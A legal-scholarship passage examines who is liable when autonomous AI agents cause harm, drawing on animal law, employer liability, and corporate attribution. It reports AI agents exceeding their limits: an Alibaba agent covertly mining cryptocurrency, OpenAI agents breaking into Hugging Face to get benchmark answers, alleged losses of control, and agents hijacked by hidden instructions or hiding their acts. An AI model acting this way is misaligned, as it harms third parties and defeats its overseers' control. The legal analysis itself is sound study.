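Like a dog, an AI agent pursues goals, and its keeper can predict only part of what it will do but can decide how much freedom to give it. Scherer suggested early on in *Digital Analogues (Intro)* (2016) that the law might treat especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like wild animals, and innocuous or proven ones like domestic animals.

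The likeness is weaker in the origin of the behaviour. No horse owner designed the horse's fear, whereas a developer trains its model's behaviour, including tendencies it never intended. English judges disagreed over how to treat trained behaviour in a case where a Manchester police dog slipped its collar and bit a policeman instead of the man he was chasing. Lord Justice Pill thought the relevant characteristic was the capacity of all Alsatians to respond to training, not this dog's trained tendency to bite. Hale disagreed, and the claim failed for another reason. If courts applied Pill's view to AI, a developer could argue that a habit it had trained into a model was not one of the model's characteristics, which would excuse it for the behaviour it had most control over. Any statute for AI agents ought to rule out that argument.

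The Act also imposes no strict liability on a breeder who has sold the animal. If a legislature copied the Act unchanged for AI agents, a developer that published its model for anyone to download and run might escape strict liability, even though it had shaped how the model behaves.

Copies of a model share its tendencies, so a single incident can warn a developer about all of them, whereas a keeper who learns that one dog bites has learned little about other dogs. But one flaw can cause damage at thousands of businesses on the same day. Insurers can cover damage by bolting horses partly because horses in different fields do not all bolt at once, so simultaneous failures of an AI model can be harder to insure.

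Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, objects that the animal analogy adds nothing. An AI cannot pay damages, so a human owner or keeper must, and Lior regards that person as simply a principal. She prefers the rule that makes employers liable for what their employees do. Both rules do make a human pay, but under different conditions. An employer is normally liable only if the employee committed a wrong, so a court would have to judge the AI agent's conduct by some standard. A keeper is liable because an animal did damage and, for most species, because the keeper knew it had a dangerous trait. The keeper rule is therefore easier to apply for a court that wants to avoid questions about machine minds.

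### The proposal to adapt the 1971 Act

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes a new law similar to the 1971 Act, with the user as the agent's keeper. The user would be strictly liable for an agent known to be dangerous, for instance because it lacked safeguards or had criminal tendencies. This conflates the Act's two branches, since the keeper of a dangerous species is liable even without knowing of the danger.

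The paper also points out a weakness in its proposal. If misbehaviour is random and sporadic, an agent may cause harm without ever having done anything dangerous before. Its user would then have known of no danger and would not be liable. Hector's owner avoided liability for much the same reason.

*Mirvahedy* suggests that the problem is smaller than it looks. The Henleys' horses were normally docile, and the Henleys were liable because Susan Henley knew how horses in general behave when terrified. Similarly, a keeper could know that agents in general sometimes break through limits when an obstacle stands between them and a difficult goal, without having seen this particular agent do it. The paper gives some evidence for such knowledge, including an Alibaba agent that, during training, hacked a server to mine cryptocurrency although nobody had asked it to. The known-trait rule would still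 not cover behaviour that no agent had shown before. It would probably also not cover behaviour that follows no pattern, because the victim could not identify the circumstances that cause it.

Treating the user as the keeper is harder to defend, because the user often knows the least about the model and cannot retrain it. The companies that run the agent fit the Act's own test of ownership or possession more naturally.

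### Are frontier agents a dangerous species?

A legislature could avoid arguments about known traits by classing frontier agents, those built on the most capable models, as a dangerous species. The Hugging Face intrusion and the more than 80 losses of control that California's Attorney General alleges give this option practical relevance.

The most practical argument for doing so is that it is hard to prove what a developer knew about its model. The evidence is mostly in the developer's own files, and even the Attorney General complains that his subpoenas got little out of OpenAI. A supplier with a $2 million claim would probably do worse. A rule that requires no proof of knowledge removes that obstacle, along with the temptation to skip testing a model to avoid learning about its faults. It costs the keeper of a well-behaved agent very little, because a keeper pays only if the agent does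 damage.

The case against starts from the reason the law is lenient about horses. In *Mirvahedy*, Lord Nicholls described the argument that everyone must accept the ordinary risks of commonly kept animals as part of the "normal give and take of life". Businesses now use agents for much ordinary work, nearly all of it harmless. Eighty losses of control is alarming, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how many runs they came from. The July intrusion is also poor evidence about an agent that orders machine parts, because OpenAI was testing the agents involved for hacking ability without the usual filters.

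Class rules are rigid as well. In *McQuaker v. Goddard*, as reported on animallaw.info, a zoo camel bit a visitor who was feeding it apples. The court counted camels as domestic because people elsewhere in the world use them as working animals, and the visitor lost. Under the 1971 Act, only domestication in the British Islands matters, so the same camel would probably be classed as dangerous today. AI models change much faster than camels do, so a court that classified one model would have to start again when its successor came out a few months later.

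"Frontier agents" looks too broad a class. The Act defines a species to include a "sub-species and variety", and a legislature could similarly define a narrower class of agents by what the system can do and how its keeper runs it. One such class could be models that can break into computer systems and are run without filters. That would cover the July test, while ordinary purchasing agents would stay under the known-trait rule.

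### The purchasing agent under both branches

If a legislature copied the Act, replacing "animal" with "AI agent", and the developer ran the model on its own servers, the developer would both own and possess the model. The manufacturing firm gave the agent its access and its work, so the firm resembles Shirley Flack with a borrowed horse. Both would probably be keepers, and the supplier could sue either.

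If the agent belonged to a dangerous class, the supplier would have to prove only that the agent caused the loss and that the defendant was its keeper. Careful testing would be no defence. Nor would the fact that an outsider had hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, just as the dog's behaviour was no defence in *Behrens*. A court could reduce the damages if the supplier had protected its own system badly, but the keeper would avoid liability entirely only if the loss was wholly the supplier's fault.

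If the agent counted as normally harmless, the supplier would have to show that the keeper knew of the trait that led to the harm. A loss of $2 million is severe. After July 2026, a developer could hardly deny knowing that agents sometimes enter systems without permission. The manufacturing firm might not have known, but it would count as knowing if the employee supervising the agent had noticed it trying other companies' login pages the month before.

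Section 23 of the American version requires a tendency that is abnormal for the category, so a developer could defend itself by showing that every company's agents break into things. The more widespread the misbehaviour, the stronger this defence would be, until a court or legislature moved the whole category into section 22. Both sections also cover only physical harm, and English courts have generally awarded financial losses under the Act only where they follow from injury or damage to property. Unless the agent damaged the supplier's equipment, the supplier could recover its losses only if a rule for AI agents defined harm more broadly.

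## Employees: the employer answers for work done on its behalf

A delivery company can choose a careful driver, train the driver well and still have to pay when the driver runs a red light and hits somebody. Whether the company knew of any dangerous habit doesn't matter, though it would for the keeper of a horse. But the driver must have committed a legal wrong, and that requirement is hard to apply when the worker is software.

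### What the victim has to show

The UK Supreme Court restated the English rule in a case about the Jehovah's Witnesses. Lord Burrows (2023), in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB*, explained that an employer is vicariously liable because someone else committed a tort. The victim has to prove that:

1. the worker committed a tort against the victim;
2. the worker was the defendant's employee, or had a relationship with the defendant much like employment;
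3. the tort was so closely connected with what the worker was authorised to do that a court can fairly treat it as done in the course of the job.

Courts decide whether a relationship is enough like employment by considering how far the defendant controlled the work, how integral the work was to the organisation, who benefited from it and who could appoint or dismiss the worker. Pay is not essential. The prison service was liable when a prisoner working in a prison kitchen carelessly dropped a heavy bag of rice on a woman's back.

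In *BXB*, an elder of a congregation raped a woman who was a close friend. The court held that his role was enough like employment, because the organisation assigned him duties and had a process for removing him. The claim failed because the rape was not closely enough connected to his work as an elder. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, he was not doing that work at the time and was abusing his position as her friend. She would not have been with him if he had not been an elder, but the court held that this was not enough, and she lost the £62,000 the trial judge had awarded her. The court added that an organisation's ability to pay does not justify extending the rule. Burrows thought the core reason for the rule was that whoever benefits from a person's work should bear the cost of wrongs committed in the course of it.

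American law is similar. Under section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment. The scope includes work the employer assigned and conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an "independent course of conduct" that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Arizona's Supreme Court adopted this test in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc* (2012). The exclusion refers to the employee's intentions, so it assumes that the worker has a mind.

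### Frolics and independent contractors

An employer is not liable when an employee abandons the job for private ends, which lawyers call being on "a frolic of his own". Two cases against the supermarket chain Morrisons show roughly when English courts hold an employer liable. In the first, an attendant at one of its petrol stations abused a customer, ordered him to leave, followed him to his car and beat him. Morrisons was liable, because dealing with customers was the attendant's job. In the second, Morrisons asked an internal auditor named Skelton to send payroll data to its outside auditors. He did so, but he also posted a copy online. Morrisons was not liable, because he posted it to take revenge on the company for disciplining him.

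Some American judges have cared less about motive. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned wheels on a drydock wall for no apparent reason. The ship fell against the drydock, damaging it. The government had to pay, although the sailor's act served no purpose of the Coast Guard. The appeals court reasoned that damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of running a ship. Section 7.07 gives more weight to the employee's purpose, so a court following it might decide the same facts differently.

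The other main limit is that a party that hires independent contractors, who run their own businesses, is usually not liable for their torts. Barclays Bank sent job applicants, many of them teenagers, to a doctor for medical examinations, and they later alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The bank arranged the appointments and supplied the examination form, but it paid the doctor by the report, and its work was a small part of his practice. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that the bank was not vicariously liable. There are exceptions, such as for especially dangerous work, and a company that chooses a contractor carelessly can still be liable for its own negligence.

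### A worker that cannot commit a tort

If a human buyer at the manufacturing firm had broken into the supplier's system, the supplier could have sued both the buyer and the firm. But the AI purchasing agent is not a legal person and owes the supplier no duty that it could breach, so on a literal reading the firm is not vicariously liable. The firm would then have escaped liability by replacing its buyer with software. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, objects to this result, and several writers have looked for a way to avoid it.

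The simplest approach is to attribute the worker's act to the employer without asking whether the worker committed a wrong. A court would treat the firm as having entered the supplier's system itself, then ask whether the firm had broken a duty of its own. Since the firm is a legal person with duties, there is someone who can have committed the wrong. Huberman cites the legal scholar Robert Stevens for a related reading of ordinary vicarious liability, in which the law attributes the employee's act to the employer, not just the liability. But Burrows wrote in *BXB* that the worker is the one who owed the duty and that vicarious liability is "precisely not a personal liability", so a lower English court would have great difficulty adopting this theory. The theory also helps less with torts that require intention or knowledge, because attributing an act to the firm does not establish what the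 firm knew or intended.

Lior, who prefers the employer's rule to the keeper's, borrows the law professor Jack Balkin's example of the golem, an artificial servant in Jewish legend whose rabbi answers for the damage it does. Her argument is mostly about incentives. The victim can do little to guard against someone else's AI, but the principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use it. These are good reasons to make the principal pay, but they apply whether or not the AI's conduct fell below any standard. Lior in fact argues for strict liability, which is closer to the rule for tigers than to the rule for employees. An employer ordinarily answers for an employee's conduct only if it was a tort. If a delivery driver is driving carefully and a child runs out from behind a parked van, the driver has committed no tort and the company owes nothing.

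Huberman still requires a wrong, but the AI can be the one that commits it. Huberman classes AI agents as "pure legal agents", a category taken from Samir Chopra and Laurence White. Their acts can make a deployer liable, but they have no rights or duties. The court judges the agent's outward conduct by what a reasonable person would have done. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian was negligent if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign and stopped. The court doesn't have to decide whether the car understood anything. Huberman acknowledges that this is a legal fiction and compares it to the way chess players treat a computer opponent as if it wanted to win.

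The fiction departs little from existing negligence law, which already ignores much of what people are thinking, including how hard a clumsy driver was trying. Judging conduct is also cheaper than looking for a fault in the software. Huberman describes an example from the law professor Ryan Abbott, in which a crane operator misjudges where to lower a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by. If a computer operating the crane makes the same mistake, the victim currently has to show that the product was defective, probably with the help of expensive experts. Abbott would have the court judge the computer's conduct as it would judge the human operator's.

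No reasonable human buyer would break into a supplier's system to get parts, so the firm would be liable for the purchasing agent's break-in however carefully it had set up and supervised the agent. Employer liability therefore covers most of the cases that negligence misses because the companies were careful. The supplier still gets nothing if the agent also behaved as a careful buyer would.

The human standard works less well for things people cannot do. Suppose an agent requests prices from a small supplier's website 50,000 times in an hour and the site crashes. No human buyer could send that many requests, even though each one would be proper on its own. A court could ask whether a reasonable person with the agent's speed would have slowed down, but it would then be inventing a standard for machines. The human standard may also become too lenient for tasks that agents normally do better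 than people, because an agent could make an error that almost every other agent avoids and still meet it.

English judges may be reluctant to treat software as a wrongdoer on their own, since that would be a large step. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, expects courts to adapt existing doctrines to AI incrementally, by analogy.

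### Is an AI agent an agent at all?

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that AI agents do not fit this definition and would not even if the law made them persons. Software cannot agree to anything. It is also controlled by too many parties, since one company trains the model, another may host it, a third may add its own instructions, and the user gives it a task. A human agent owes the principal undivided loyalty, whereas a model may have to refuse a user's request because its developer's rules forbid it. The paper imagines a literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI to pitch authors' manuscripts, and concludes that LitAI, not the software, is the author's legal agent.

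That conclusion seems right, but most of the argument is about whether users can trust the companies that serve them. The supplier in the purchasing example was never owed any loyalty, and its claim doesn't depend on who was. Huberman also replies that the law demands consent and loyalty from human agents because their own interests might lead them astray, and that an AI has no such interests. That last premise is contestable, because training can leave a model with tendencies nobody asked for, such as the Alibaba agent's cryptocurrency mining. For the supplier's claim, though, such tendencies are another reason to hold somebody liable for the AI, whether or not "agent" is the accurate word for it.

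The paper's more damaging point is that a common test for the scope of employment doesn't work for software. Courts often decide whether an employee was doing the job by asking about private motives, but factors like fatigue, drink and grudges don't apply to an AI agent. The paper suggests treating everything the agent does as within scope, which would make its provider liable for more than an employer is for a human employee.

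Cullen O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 4*, written in a personal capacity, objects to relying on vicarious liability to keep AI agents within the law. O'Keefe imagines an agent that wants to benefit its principal and therefore takes the principal's possible liability into account. There are four problems:

- A capable agent may find it easier to hide what it did than to obey the law.
- Legal scholars disagree about whether vicarious liability applies to AI at all.
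- A human employee can normally be sued as well as the employer, but an AI cannot, so the law would constrain the AI less than a person doing the same work.
- An agent able to predict its principal's liability must already be able to judge whether an act is illegal. It would be simpler to have it refuse illegal acts directly.

O'Keefe considers the last of these decisive, and it is persuasive as advice to someone designing an agent, because an agent that avoids only the crimes its owner would have to pay for is poorly designed. But someone has to be willing to build a better one, and a company that must pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to do so. O'Keefe accepts that giving principals an incentive to constrain their agents seems important, and later proposed with co-authors that the law give AI systems duties of their own.

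Evasion is harder to answer because it prevents compensation as well as deterrence. A supplier that never discovers who broke into its system cannot sue anyone. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers may also evade liability by discarding their logs or splitting a system across several companies and countries. Vicarious liability makes this worse in one respect, because a company that must pay even if it was careful has less reason to keep records showing its care. A legislature that adopted the rule for AI would probably need to require companies to keep logs as well.

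### Frolic, or a risk of the job?

The firm authorised its purchasing agent to find sellers, negotiate and place orders. Both tests probably put the agent's break-in within the scope of that job. The firm can argue that breaking into a computer is not a way of buying parts, but the petrol station attendant's employer was liable even though his job did not include beating customers. The agent broke in to get the parts it had been told to get and, unlike Skelton, was not acting on a grudge. The firm's position is weaker still under section 7.07, because the break-in served the firm's purpose, however badly.

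The answer changes if the agent gets into the supplier's system and uses the servers to mine cryptocurrency. A human buyer who did this would be on a frolic, because the mining was not done for the firm, and the supplier could sue only the buyer. With an AI agent there is no human buyer to sue, so the supplier could be left with nothing. The law professor David Vladeck has warned that the agency relationship may break down when a machine decides on its own course of action.

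Huberman would avoid this by asking, as the court did in *Bushey*, whether the harm was a characteristic risk of the task. Hitting someone is a characteristic risk of driving, including for a self-driving car. In Huberman's contrasting example, a car starts its engine in a closed garage to recharge its battery and kills someone with carbon monoxide, which may not be a characteristic risk of driving. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the break-in meets this test fairly easily. The mining is a harder case because it has little to do with purchasing, but it would be covered if a court described the risk more broadly, as the risk of giving an unpredictable system access to the internet.

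The broader description is better, because if departing from the task takes an agent out of scope, the deployer's defence gets stronger the further the agent strays from its instructions. The autonomy defence, which section 1714.46 forbids in California, has the same flaw, and a deployer there who argued that its agent had departed from its task would come very close to raising it.

*Agents Aren't Agents* suggests treating all of an AI agent's conduct as within scope, which would avoid the problem entirely. Though this may look harsh when an outsider hijacks the agent with hidden instructions, an employee who falls for a fraudster's email while doing the accounts is still doing their job. The court would then ask whether a reasonable person in the agent's place would have fallen for it, which seems more useful than asking whether the conduct was within scope.

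Scope would hardly be in dispute in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had set its agents hacking tasks. Breaking into computers was the job, and only the target was wrong. Hugging Face's difficulty would be the lack of a wrongdoer for OpenAI to answer for, unless a court accepted one of the ways around that problem.

### Who is the employer?

The developer trained the purchasing agent's model and can change or withdraw it. The manufacturing firm chose the task, gave the agent its access and wanted the parts. Huberman leaves open which of them should count as the deployer. The firm, as the user, is more like an employer, because the agent is doing its work. But the developer built in the tendencies that led to the harm, and making it liable would be a smaller change to the law, since product makers are already liable for defects.

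*BXB* offers some guidance on who counts as the employer. The woman sued the trustees of the local congregation, but Burrows doubted that they could be the elder's employer, because the British branch office had the power to appoint or remove him and they did not. A firm that merely subscribes to an AI service can stop using it, which is a kind of dismissal, but it cannot retrain the model or change the rules the developer built into it.

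The firm could also argue that it hired an independent contractor. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers for thousands of customers and charges by the task somewhat resembles the doctor in the Barclays case. The firm would then usually escape vicarious liability, and the supplier would have to treat the developer as the employer. The argument is much weaker if the firm connects the model to its own accounts, writes its standing instructions and watches it work every day, because the firm then controls the manner and means of the work, which is section 7.07's test for an employer. Many deployments will fall between these two, and companies will probably draft their contracts accordingly.

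A court can sometimes hold more than one organization liable for the same person's wrongdoing. When members of a Catholic teaching order abused boys at a residential school, both the order and the bodies that managed the school were vicariously liable. In 2005 an English court held two companies liable for a fitter's mate who flooded a factory, the one that supplied the worker and the one directing the work. An agent that one company trains and another directs resembles a worker on loan, and holding both companies liable would spare the supplier an argument over the contract between them.

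### Mobley v. Workday

An American court has applied agency reasoning in a case about software, though it did not treat the software as the agent. Workday sells tools that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

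Workday replied that it was not the employer. But federal discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed the main claims to continue on that basis. If Mobley's allegations were true, employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of deciding which applicants to reject. Lin saw no reason to treat the company differently because it did that job with software instead of people. The maker of a spreadsheet that only sorted applicants according to an employer's instructions would not have been an agent.

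*Agents Aren't Agents* also treats the company as the agent and the software as its means of doing the work. Assigning the roles this way avoids the problem of the missing wrongdoer, because Workday is a legal person that can break the law. But vicarious liability makes the principal liable for the agent's wrong, whereas Mobley used the agency relationship as the basis for a claim against the agent itself. In the purchasing example, the same reasoning would make the developer the firm's agent. This would not directly help the supplier, whose claim does not rest on a statute that makes agents liable as employers.

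In May 2025 Lin preliminarily approved the age claim as a nationwide collective action, open to applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and neither ruling decided whether they do.

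## Corporations: how the law assigns acts and knowledge to an entity without a mind

Workday is a legal person and can break the law, but it has no mind with which to intend anything. Many laws apply only to someone who acted knowingly or on purpose. To apply such a law to a company, a court uses attribution, a legal rule that treats one party's act or knowledge as another's. The British judge Lord Hoffmann thought a company consisted of little more than such rules. *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (Horder, 2025) quotes him denying that there was any "company as such" behind them.

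Under nearly all the existing rules, courts find intent in a company by attributing a human being's intent to it. This makes the rules difficult to extend to AI agents, though if courts can find intent in a company, perhaps they can also find it in the company's software.

### Can a company deserve blame?

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can be a moral agent. Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting, in which the three owners of a workshop must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electric shocks. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

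| | Is the danger serious? | Would the guard work? | Can we bear the loss? | Buy the guard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Owner B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Owner C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every owner votes against the guard, yet a majority accepts each of the reasons for buying it. If the workshop follows the majority on each reason, it has to buy a guard that none of its owners wanted. If it follows the vote on the guard, its decision contradicts its stated reasons. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes take a position that its members reject, and List and Pettit conclude that organised groups can have attitudes of their own.

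They then set three conditions for responsibility. An agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. They think a company can meet all three because it can put moral questions on its agenda, collect evidence from its members, and arrange its procedures so that somebody carries out the decision.

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez replies that only human beings carry out a company's acts, and that a company "intends" things only in a figurative sense. On this view, the voting puzzle shows only that a procedure can produce a result nobody wanted, which is also true of a badly designed spreadsheet. Amy Sepinwall argues that blame requires a capacity to feel emotions such as guilt, which companies lack. The critics seem right about guilt, but List and Pettit's conditions do not mention feelings, so an AI agent that could reliably judge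 moral reasons and act on them might also meet those conditions. List drew this parallel himself in a 2021 paper on group agency and artificial intelligence.

Courts have ruled on whether to punish companies while philosophers still disagree about whether companies are moral agents. Horder points out that denying companies moral agency can support two opposite conclusions. One is that punishing a company makes no sense. The other is that the moral objection to punishing one person for another's crime does not protect companies, because it exists for the sake of moral agents. American federal courts have leaned towards punishing companies, while English courts have been more reluctant.

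### Where courts look for a company's intent

The broadest rule attributes any employee's intent to the corporation. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad published a rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit, then quietly refunded 5 cents to keep the business from moving to boats. Federal law prohibited such refunds. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the railroad $108,000. The railroad objected that the fine punished innocent stockholders, who had never authorised a crime and could not have.

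The Supreme Court upheld the fine. It held that companies could be charged with the "knowledge and purposes of their agents", provided that those agents were acting within their authority. It reasoned that companies carried on most interstate trade and that laws punishing only individuals had failed to stop the refunds. The prosecution still has to find an employee with the guilty state of mind, and the company can escape liability if that employee was acting outside the job or purely for private gain. Telling staff not to break the law does not generally protect the company.

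English courts looked to much more senior people in the company. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf, because the shop's manager had failed to check. The offence did not require intent, but Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault lay with "another person". The House of Lords accepted that the manager was another person. He was one of hundreds of shop managers, and only those at the top, the company's "directing mind", counted as Tesco.

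For crimes that require intent, this rule means that the prosecution must find a director, or someone of similar standing, who is guilty. Large companies escape conviction most easily, because their directors seldom handle the transaction that goes wrong. Even a chief executive may not be senior enough, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's guide to the latest reform, *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability to all* (2026). Horder gives the best defence of the old rule, arguing that if an employee defied the board to commit fraud, convicting the company of that fraud would misrepresent the company.

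Parliament has since extended attribution down to senior managers. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, *Attributing criminal liability for economic crimes to certain bodies*, made a company guilty of an economic crime that a senior manager committed within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced it on 29 June 2026 and covers every offence. A senior manager is "an individual" who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation.

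No prosecutor had used the 2023 version by July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke, but an older case shows what has changed. The Court of Appeal quashed Andrews Weatherfoil's corruption conviction although the company's managing director, a technical director and the manager of its housing division had all been involved in corrupt deals. Horder expects that such a company would now probably lose. A good compliance programme is no defence, and a company can be guilty even when the manager was stealing from it. It can still argue that the manager was not senior enough, but the outcome will often be hard to predict. For example, a court might have to decide whether the editor of one newspaper runs a "substantial part" of a company that owns two newspapers, or of one that owns twenty.

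Sometimes no single person knows enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above that amount but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second another part and a third the rest, the bank knew all of it. A federal appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that when companies divide work among employees, they also divide knowledge.

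Pooling what employees know can give a fuller picture of the facts, but pooling their innocent purposes cannot produce a guilty intent. The appeals court therefore looked for separate evidence that the bank had broken the law wilfully, including its indifference to its reporting duties. English law rejects pooling, and another American appeals court refused in 2010 to accept it as proof that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims. Even where a court accepts pooling, a company can escape liability by showing that a necessary fact never reached anyone who worked for it.

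The last method makes it a crime for a company to fail to prevent someone else's crime. Under section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if a person associated with it bribes someone for the company's benefit. The prosecution does not have to show that the company intended a bribe. Section 199 of the 2023 Act does the same for fraud, but only for organisations that meet two of three thresholds: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. A company is not guilty if it had reasonable procedures to prevent the crime, or if the person was acting only for themselves. Suppose a bank's adviser tricks a customer into investing in a firm the adviser secretly owns. In Horder's view, the customer may win damages from the bank, but the bank is not guilty of failing to prevent the fraud, because the adviser did not mean to benefit the bank or its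 customers.

Horder would make this the main form of corporate crime, because it accurately describes what the company did wrong. That seems right, since a board that ignored obvious signs of bribery did fail to prevent it, whether or not boards or companies have minds.

### When the software did the thinking

All of these rules require a human being to be involved. Failure-to-prevent offences require a person who committed the underlying crime, and an AI agent could not be a senior manager, even if it ran a large part of the company, because it is not "an individual".

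Diamantis argues in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* that companies have a reason to automate too early, because they could avoid liability for conduct that would be illegal if their staff did it. A trading program might use inside information, or several retailers' programs might settle on matching high prices, without any employee intending it. He proposes that when a company uses an algorithm to do an employee's job, courts should treat the company as having the mental state it would have had if employees had behaved the same way.

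*The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis, 2020) supports parity between employees and automated systems with a theory from the philosophy of mind, on which a person's mind can include tools that help them think, such as a calculator or a card index. It concludes that courts should sometimes treat a company as if it "knows" what is on its servers and "intends" what its automated systems decide. The theory supports parity less well than the argument about incentives does, because it assumes there is already a mind to extend, and critics of corporate moral agency deny that a company has one. A legislature could adopt parity without the theory, simply to stop companies from avoiding liability by replacing staff with automated systems.

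Parity is hard to apply to corporate knowledge in practice. Someone with a card index looks things up in it, but a company may store billions of lines of logs that nobody has read. If the company counted as knowing everything in them, it would know far more than any employer of human beings. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge that companies could record and courts could examine. Some limit on what counts as known is necessary, and a sensible one would include only facts the company could have found with a reasonable search. This is close to the negligence standard of what the company should have known.

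Diamantis later proposed a simpler approach in *Employed Algorithms* (2022). A company would be liable for an algorithm as it is for a human employee if it had substantial control over the algorithm and benefited substantially from it. This test would identify which company is liable, but for a crime of intent, a court would still have to decide what the algorithm intended.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so a rule that depends on intention could let whoever uses them escape liability. They would instead hold the people and companies behind the AI to objective standards, which judge conduct regardless of intent. In copyright, for example, they would ask whether an AI company had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement, instead of arguing over each output.

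Ayres and Balkin's proposal is the more honest approach because it does not require a court to pretend that anyone intended the act. It also gives developers a clear reason to take care. But a court cannot use it to apply an existing statute that contains the word "intentionally", because reading that word as "carelessly" would rewrite the law. The proposal would therefore mostly need legislation.

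*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule. It cites experiments in which agents kept pursuing a goal and came up with strategies. The agent would not become a legal person, because, in the law firm Jones Walker's summary of the argument, attribution "can operate without status". Whether this is fair depends on the purpose of the rule. Treating a planned intrusion differently from a random software crash is reasonable when the aim is to compensate the victim, but it is harder to defend when the aim is to condemn the company as a criminal.

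*Operational Agency* accepts that an AI system can perform a prohibited act, such as entering a protected computer, but holds that it cannot have a guilty mind. A court would look at what the system was pursuing, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and use these as evidence about the people who built and ran it. If an agent repeatedly tried stolen passwords, for instance, the court would ask who trained it, who tested it and who saw the results. This approach fits existing law well, but it leaves the same gap when those people were careful, because there is no human fault to find.

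### Quoine v B2C2

Singapore's highest court faced a version of the problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used a computer program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off its market data, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the normal price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. But no human at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened. The majority reasoned that because the program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, the relevant knowledge was its programmer's. He had set an extreme price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case market data failed. The court asked whether he had known that only someone making a mistake would accept such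 a price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that mistake. It found that he had not, and B2C2 won.

Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His test is objective, much like the standards Ayres and Balkin favour.

The majority's approach suits an AI agent much less well than a program whose author wrote the number at issue into it. Nobody at the purchasing agent's developer wrote an instruction to enter a supplier's system, and the people who trained the model may never have heard of the supplier. A court could ask what they knew about the model's general tendencies, but they would nearly always have known something about the risk and nothing about the particular act. The trial judge in *Quoine* had left open whether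 the law would need a different answer for a program with, in effect, a mind of its own.

### Hacking laws when no human chose the target

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue for their losses. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. California's Penal Code section 502, the computer crime law that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking, requires knowing access. The supplier in the purchasing example would want to use both statutes, but neither contains a rule for access by an AI agent that no human told to break in.

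OpenAI's agents are the obvious test case for how the law assigns acts and knowledge to a corporation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), their task was to score as highly as possible on ExploitGym, a test of hundreds of real software flaws. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke in to get them. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to hack, but only inside the test.

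Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a company in this position could be liable under the federal statute's recklessness provision. Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and testing a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world might well be reckless. But that provision covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is enough only for the damage element, so their argument does not establish intentional access, which is the hardest element to prove.

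The two precedents have the same limit, because both defendants intended the initial act, even if they did not intend the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers. He meant the program to enter other people's computers but did not mean to cause the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge let a claim go ahead over a remote software update that had allegedly damaged a car's system. Porsche meant to send the update, though it may not have meant to cause damage. OpenAI, by contrast, says it did not mean its agents to leave the test.

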